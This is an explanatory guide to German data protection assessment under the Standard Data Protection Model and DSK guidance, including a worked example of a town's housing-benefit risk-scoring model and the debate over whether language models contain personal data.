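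For these, the application can encrypt all files due for deletion in the same month with one key. At the deadline the town destroys the key, which makes the copies in every backup unreadable. The town has to store the keys outside the ordinary backups, because otherwise restoring a backup would also restore the key. It also needs a spare copy of each key, because losing the only copy early would make about 1,000 files unreadable while the town still needs them. At the deadline it has to destroy both copies.

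Unreadable data are not quite the same as deleted data, because someone might one day break the encryption. The six-month limit keeps this risk small. The town should explain the choice in its DPIA and test it by restoring an old backup and trying to open an expired file.

### Comparing, deciding and repeating

The DSK organises the work as a cycle of planning, implementing, checking and improving. During planning, the town writes down a target for each measure, such as restoring files within one working day. It also decides which logs and documents it will need to check whether it met the target.

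Suppose the first restore drill takes three days. The assessor then has to decide whether this functional gap is also a legal one. Article 32 of the GDPR requires a controller to be able to restore access to personal data quickly after an incident. Three days is probably too long for people who may miss a rent payment, which would make the gap a legal deficiency. The town's leadership has to choose a remedy, perhaps paying for a standby server, and the IT department then repeats the drill. If the town cannot make the processing lawful by proportionate means, it has to stop the processing.

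Missing measures are usually easy to spot, but a measure that is not in the catalogue, such as the town's monthly deletion keys, is harder to judge. The controller has to show that it works as well as the reference measure and suits the level of risk. The authorities' inspections usually follow the same cycle, so the town can reuse its targets, logs and test results in an inspection.

A new system generally needs several rounds. The town could complete one each for the test phase, a pilot and live operation. It must also revise the DPIA when the processing changes substantially or new risks emerge.

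### Common errors

The SDM and IT-Grundschutz both derive standard measures from goals, adjust them to the risk and provide a catalogue. But IT-Grundschutz covers the organisation's whole network of systems, while the SDM examines one processing activity at a time. Rost also sees a difference in the choice of equipment. IT-Grundschutz lets an organisation use whatever works and can be operated securely, but the SDM rules out products that fail to meet the requirements of the processing. Many security specialists and data protection officers still treat the SDM as IT-Grundschutz with a few extra measures. Rost suspects that this view is attractive because it spares an organisation internal conflicts.

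Encryption does not restrain the organisation itself, so Rost advises using it to protect against outsiders and controlling insiders by separating data, systems and roles. Security measures can themselves violate data protection, for example when a camera guarding the server room films staff on their breaks.

Another error is to rate the risk to the organisation rather than to the person affected. An organisation that wrongly refuses someone a benefit may even save money. In IT security, an organisation may accept a risk or transfer it to an insurer, whereas the DSK allows a controller to accept only the risk that remains after it has reached an adequate level of protection. If the SDM and IT-Grundschutz produce different ratings, the town can apply the measures for the higher one or find out why they differ, but data protection law is decisive.

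Assessors with a security background also tend to grade each goal separately. IT-Grundschutz permits this, so a system can have a normal need for availability and a high need for confidentiality. The SDM's threshold analysis produces one level for the whole processing activity, and that level applies to all the goals and equipment. Rost's reason is that the principles in Article 5 always apply together.

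Although the same protection level applies to every goal, the controller sets specific targets for each one, including how long an outage people can tolerate. A housing office therefore hardly needs the availability of an emergency call centre, and a limit of one working day can be adequate for housing benefit even though the risk is high. The single level mainly prevents the town from protecting confidentiality thoroughly while treating transparency and intervenability as optional.

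### How widely organisations use the SDM

Rost estimated in 2025 that a few tens of thousands of Germany's roughly four million organisations use the SDM, but his sources are weak. His footnote cites a question to Perplexity, an AI search engine, about how many organisations there are in Germany, which supports at most the four million figure. He also thinks that IT-Grundschutz is about twenty times as common and has 250,000 to 280,000 users. That would mean only 12,500 to 14,000 use the SDM, which is at the bottom of his range. The IT-Grundschutz figure comes from a press release about companies' readiness for NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive.

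The ULD surveyed SDM users and makers of SDM software in July 2022. Citing its results, Rost writes that private companies and smaller organisations mostly treat the SDM as general guidance or apply only parts of it. Stiftung Datenschutz, a data protection foundation, offers such organisations a step-by-step guide to the measures. Rost expects use of the SDM to decline if organisations and authorities take the GDPR less seriously.

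An assessor should therefore not expect a software supplier to know the SDM. It is more practical to ask the supplier how the product deletes a record, what it logs and how long a restore takes.

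## Checking an AI system against the goals

Unlike an ordinary database, an AI system contains a model, which is a set of numbers that a program has adjusted to fit training data. When a town deletes a housing-benefit file from its database, the numbers in the model stay the same. An assessor therefore has to examine the model separately, and the DSK has published two papers on how to do this with the protection goals.

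### From the 2019 position paper to the 2025 guidance

The DSK (2019) issued the first as a position paper that November. The paper sorts measures by goal and by six phases: design, refining raw data into training data, training, validation, use, and feeding results back into the system. The annex has 69 entries, of which 25 serve transparency and 23 integrity. Only four serve intervenability. These cover stopping the system and reviewing or contesting its decisions, but not removing someone's data from a model.

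In 2019 the DSK also said that controllers had to choose a fully predictable system over an unpredictable one if it worked about as well. Anyone who chose a neural network over a decision tree had to give reasons.

The successor is the DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen bei der Entwicklung* (June 2025). It covers the seven goals in each of four phases, which makes 28 combinations. The DSK gives AI-specific advice for 22 of them. For the other six, marked with a dash below, the DSK sees no requirements beyond those for any IT system.

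| Goal | Design | Development | Introduction | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Document the dataset and the design choices | Record who prepared the data, where training runs and how validation works | Explain why the organisation uses AI and which settings are fixed | Reproducible output, repeated tests |
| Data minimisation | Use as few data and attributes as will do | Let the model reproduce personal data only if the purpose requires it | Ship training data only if the model needs them to run | Retrain if some data prove unnecessary |
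| Unlinkability | Do not derive forbidden attributes | Train only for the chosen purpose | – | – |
| Intervenability | Leave time for people to exercise their rights before training | Build in ways to question the output | – | Human review, correction, erasure, restriction |
| Availability | Keep data quickly accessible | Make training robust against failures | – | – |
| Integrity | Check data quality and compare groups | Keep test data separate, prevent manipulation | – | Watch for changes in the model and its subject |
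| Confidentiality | Choose techniques that limit leaks | Test for memorised data | Protect models that contain personal data | Prevent extraction of data |

The DSK wrote its advice mainly for manufacturers and developers, who are usually the controllers during design and development. During introduction and operation, the controller is the organisation that uses the system. That organisation can turn the same advice into questions for its supplier.

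### Design: the training files and the postcode

Suppose the town receives 12,000 housing-benefit applications a year and wants to sort them by how likely they are to contain mistakes. It trains a model on 40,000 past files, in which caseworkers noted whether they had to correct anything. The model gives each new application a score from 0 to 100. Applications above 70 go through an extra check that takes three weeks, and caseworkers still make every decision. The town builds the model itself, so it is the controller in all four phases.

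Finding a legal basis is already difficult. People filled in these forms to get help with their rent, and in 2019 the DSK treated training as a separate purpose. The town must therefore either have an explicit legal basis or meet the conditions for a change of purpose. *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), a DSK resolution from December, asked lawmakers for new legal bases in several areas, including the reuse of existing data to develop an organisation's own specialised models, which is what the town is doing. The town should get legal advice on this before it spends money on training. The rest of the example assumes that it found a legal basis.

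Next the town documents the dataset. The DSK recommends a standard datasheet that records what the data consist of, where they came from, whom they concern, when and why they were collected, and the dataset's version. Suppliers of bought data may already have one. The town's datasheet would give the period the files cover, which might show that some are past their ten-year deletion deadline. The town should also ask whether synthetic or anonymised data would do, and start with a small pilot.

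Each file contains a postcode, which the DSK uses as its example of a proxy, an attribute that indirectly reveals another one. In this case it may reveal a person's origin. Two goals apply:

- Data minimisation: the model already has the applicant's rent and income, so the town has to show why it needs the postcode too.
- Unlinkability: if the law forbids the use of an attribute, nobody may derive it from harmless-looking data either, even as an intermediate result.

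Data minimisation is easier to apply because the assessor only has to find that the postcode is unnecessary, whereas applying unlinkability would require showing that the model infers people's origin. Removing the postcode may not be enough, though, because rent and household size can carry some of the same information.

A direct test would need data on applicants' origin, which are sensitive. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a controller can process personal data to avoid bias if the stated purpose specifically includes this and other data would not be enough. Processing special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, also requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The town can begin less intrusively by comparing results between districts.

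People need time to exercise their rights before training starts. Where the controller has to inform them, the DSK requires a reasonable interval between collecting the data, informing people and training the model, but it doesn't specify a number of days. The town could write to everyone concerned and wait six weeks. If someone objects during that period, the town can delete their row before training, whereas a later objection may require training the model again.

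### Development: error rates and memorised data

The town tests the model on files that it kept out of the training data. The model wrongly sends 60 of 1,000 faultless applications from the old town to the extra check (6%), compared with 140 of 1,000 from the station district (14%). An overall error rate of 10% would hide this difference.

This fault falls under the integrity goal, which also covers discriminatory profiling. The DSK recommends comparing a model's performance across groups as early as the pilot. The test needs to be large enough, because with 50 files from each district, the same error rates would mean three errors in one and seven in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

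The remedy depends on the cause. If the training data contains too few files from the station district, the town can add more. The DSK warns that one-sided data minimisation can cause bias. But if caseworkers used to check applicants from that district more strictly, and so recorded more mistakes there, adding more files of the same kind would only confirm the pattern. The town would then have to correct the records or give up the model.

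Developers also have to test for memorised data. Generative models, which produce text or images, can sometimes repeat training data word for word. The DSK wants developers to check whether this can happen through ordinary use or a deliberate attack. Versions saved during training may be more vulnerable than the finished model.

The town's model produces only a score, so it will not output anyone's income. An attacker might still be able to tell whether a particular person's file was in the training data (membership inference). Here, that would reveal that the person once applied for housing benefit. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks to test for, along with attempts to reconstruct training data. It adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered.

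### Introduction and operation: reproducible scores and forced pauses

The type of model determines whether the town has to install the training data too. A neural network runs without them, but a nearest-neighbour model needs them because it compares each new case with stored ones. If caseworkers ran a nearest-neighbour model offline, every laptop would hold all 40,000 files. A central web application would avoid this.

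The DSK requires a system in use to produce reproducible output if it supports decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Such decisions may rest on probabilities but not on chance, so the same application must get the same score each time unless the town has changed the model and documented the change. An assessor can check this by submitting 100 test applications twice. A language model that summarises applicants' letters may vary its wording as long as the content relevant to the decision stays the same.

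For intervenability, the DSK suggests several ways to make human review more than a formality. The system can wait until a person has checked the output, block the confirmation button for a fixed time, or display how uncertain the score is. The DSK cites no evidence that a forced pause makes people think harder, and a caseworker can spend the pause on something else. The town should therefore record how often caseworkers overrule the score. The review is not working if they hardly ever do so in the station district, where the model is wrong about 14% of faultless applications.

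### Deleting one person from a model

A woman asks the town to erase her data. She last received housing benefit eleven years ago, but her file was still in the database when the town copied training data from it. Keeping her file past the deletion deadline violates the goal of data minimisation, and failing to handle her request would violate intervenability.

The GDPR has exceptions to the right to erasure, but none seems to apply here. Following the DSK, the town would proceed like this:

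1. It deletes her file from the database and the training data, along with any stored inputs and outputs about her.
2. It decides whether the model contains her data. The DSK generally assumes this at least when the information was in the training data and has also appeared in an output.
3. If so, it trains a new model without her file or applies machine unlearning, which means retraining the existing model so that it loses the effect of particular data.
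4. It proves that this worked. After machine unlearning, nobody should be able to tell from the model that her data were in the training set.
5. It deletes the old model, unless logging or transparency duties require it to keep a copy.

The second step is hard to apply to a ranking model because her details will never appear in an output. The DSK's rule only describes a case in which a model usually contains the data, and does not establish that other models are free of it. The town would therefore have to test for membership inference. Retraining is probably simpler, since a model of this size might take an hour to train on the remaining 39,999 files. The town can then use the list of training files to prove that her file was left out. If it chose machine unlearning instead, it would have to keep a locked copy of her file until the test was over, because the test requires it.

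Until the new model is ready, the town can use a filter that blocks outputs about her. The DSK accepts filters as a stopgap but does not count them as deletion. A filter leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so anyone who gets around it or obtains a copy of the model may still be able to extract the data.

This procedure can be extremely expensive for large language models because, according to the DSK, training runs often last months. In a December 2025 resolution, passed with 16 votes in favour and one abstention, the DSK conceded that retraining a whole language model could take disproportionate effort. It asked European lawmakers to consider other safeguards that would protect people equally well. The resolution does not change the law. A controller that considers retraining disproportionate should document the expected effort and the safeguards it uses instead.

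### Whether a language model contains personal data

All of this assumes that a model can contain personal data. In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) disputes this for large language models because of how they process text. These models split text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". They then store numbers that express how tokens relate, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü".

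The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and exam answers as personal data because they point to a particular person. Hamburg's data protection authority thinks the relationships between tokens don't point to anyone in this way. It knows that researchers have extracted training data from models, but it doesn't consider such attacks a realistic means of identification because they are so laborious and possibly illegal. It also points out that a model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence.

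If Hamburg is right, people can demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. An organisation could also use a model that its developer had trained unlawfully.

Five months later, the EDPB took a different position. It considers that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone extracts their data from the model directly, and that their data appear in response to a query, even by accident. The assessment must consider all means someone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities therefore have to decide case by case, and a public model needs stricter testing than one that only employees can access.

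The EDPB has the better argument. Any text file consists of numbers that mean nothing individually, so the test should be whether someone can recover the sentence about Mia Müller. Hamburg replies that no key restores the complete training data, but recovering that one sentence would be enough to give her grounds for complaint. Hamburg's point about coincidence is stronger. The DSK's rule, which is to check for the information in both the training data and an output, partly answers it.

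Other German authorities also disagree with Hamburg. The federal commissioner stated in a press release (BfDI, 2025) that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. Baden-Württemberg's authority believes that the numbers in an AI system can make a person identifiable, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

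An assessor should therefore plan for the EDPB's test, even in Hamburg. The controller has to supply the evidence, including its risk analysis, the measures it took during training, and a record of who tested the model, how they tested it and what they found. If the authority is not convinced by this evidence that the model is anonymous, it can find a breach of accountability. Hamburg's paper does not apply to the town's ranking model, because it covers only language models.

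### What the 2025 guidance leaves out

The DSK does not cover the law on web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, but it does give some practical rules. Developers may not collect data from sites that carry a clear objection to this use, for instance in a robots.txt file, and they must not train on obviously unlawful datasets, such as a leak from the darknet. A developer who follows these rules may still have no legal basis for scraping.

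The guidance also omits the special problems of building someone else's model into a new system. This is a serious gap, since many organisations will buy a model rather than train one. The EDPB covers part of it with three scenarios for models that someone trained unlawfully:

- The same organisation trains and uses the model, which still contains personal data. The authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the use unlawful too.
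- Another organisation uses such a model. It must first make an appropriate check of where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The greater the risk of its own use, the more thorough the check has to be.
- The developer has made the model truly anonymous. The original breach then does not affect its later use.

A town that buys a language model is in the second scenario and should keep a record of its check. The DSK's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024) is another source for organisations that only use AI, and it concentrates on language models.

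The empty cell for unlinkability in operation is harder to justify. Suppose the town's fraud investigators ask for a list of everyone who scored above 90. The model produced the scores to sort applications, and handing them over would turn a guess about mistakes into a suspicion of fraud. In 2019 the DSK had a rule for this, which applied purpose limitation to a system's outputs and required controllers to prevent anyone from unlawfully combining them.

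The DSK states that using inputs and outputs for further training is a change of purpose. This problem is specific to AI, although the DSK could reply that purpose limitation applies to every IT system. Its advice on further training appears under data minimisation, where someone checking unlinkability could miss it. An assessor should fill the empty cell by asking who else receives the scores and whether the system learns from new applications.

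### Guidance since June 2025

In October 2025 the DSK published 18 pages of guidance on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) (*Datenschutzkonferenz veröffentlicht Orientierungshilfe zu KI-Systemen mit Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*, 2025). In a RAG system, a language model searches an organisation's own documents and then uses them to write its answer. The ULD taught the method at its summer academy that year, and its slides, *RAG-Systeme* (2025), present it as a remedy for answers that sound plausible but are false.

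RAG makes some deletions easier because the documents remain in a database outside the model, where the town can correct or erase them in the usual way. But the system can combine documents from several departments to answer a single question, which is another reason to check unlinkability during operation. Each time the town adds documents, it also has to check whether everyone who can use the system is allowed to see them.

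The ULD also works on algorithmic systems in policing. According to the DSK's March minutes (2026), Schleswig-Holstein reported on a working group's discussion of new investigative powers, including biometric matching and searches across separate investigations. Hansen served on the federal government's Data Ethics Commission in 2018 and 2019.

The federal commissioner has published a handout on AI in the federal administration, and Loschelder's *Handreichung der BfDI* (2026) recommends it to companies as well. According to the DSK minutes, the EDPB was still preparing guidelines in March 2026 on anonymisation, on generative AI and scraping, and on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. An assessor should check whether these have appeared before relying on the 2024 opinion alone, particularly when assessing a claim that a model is anonymous.
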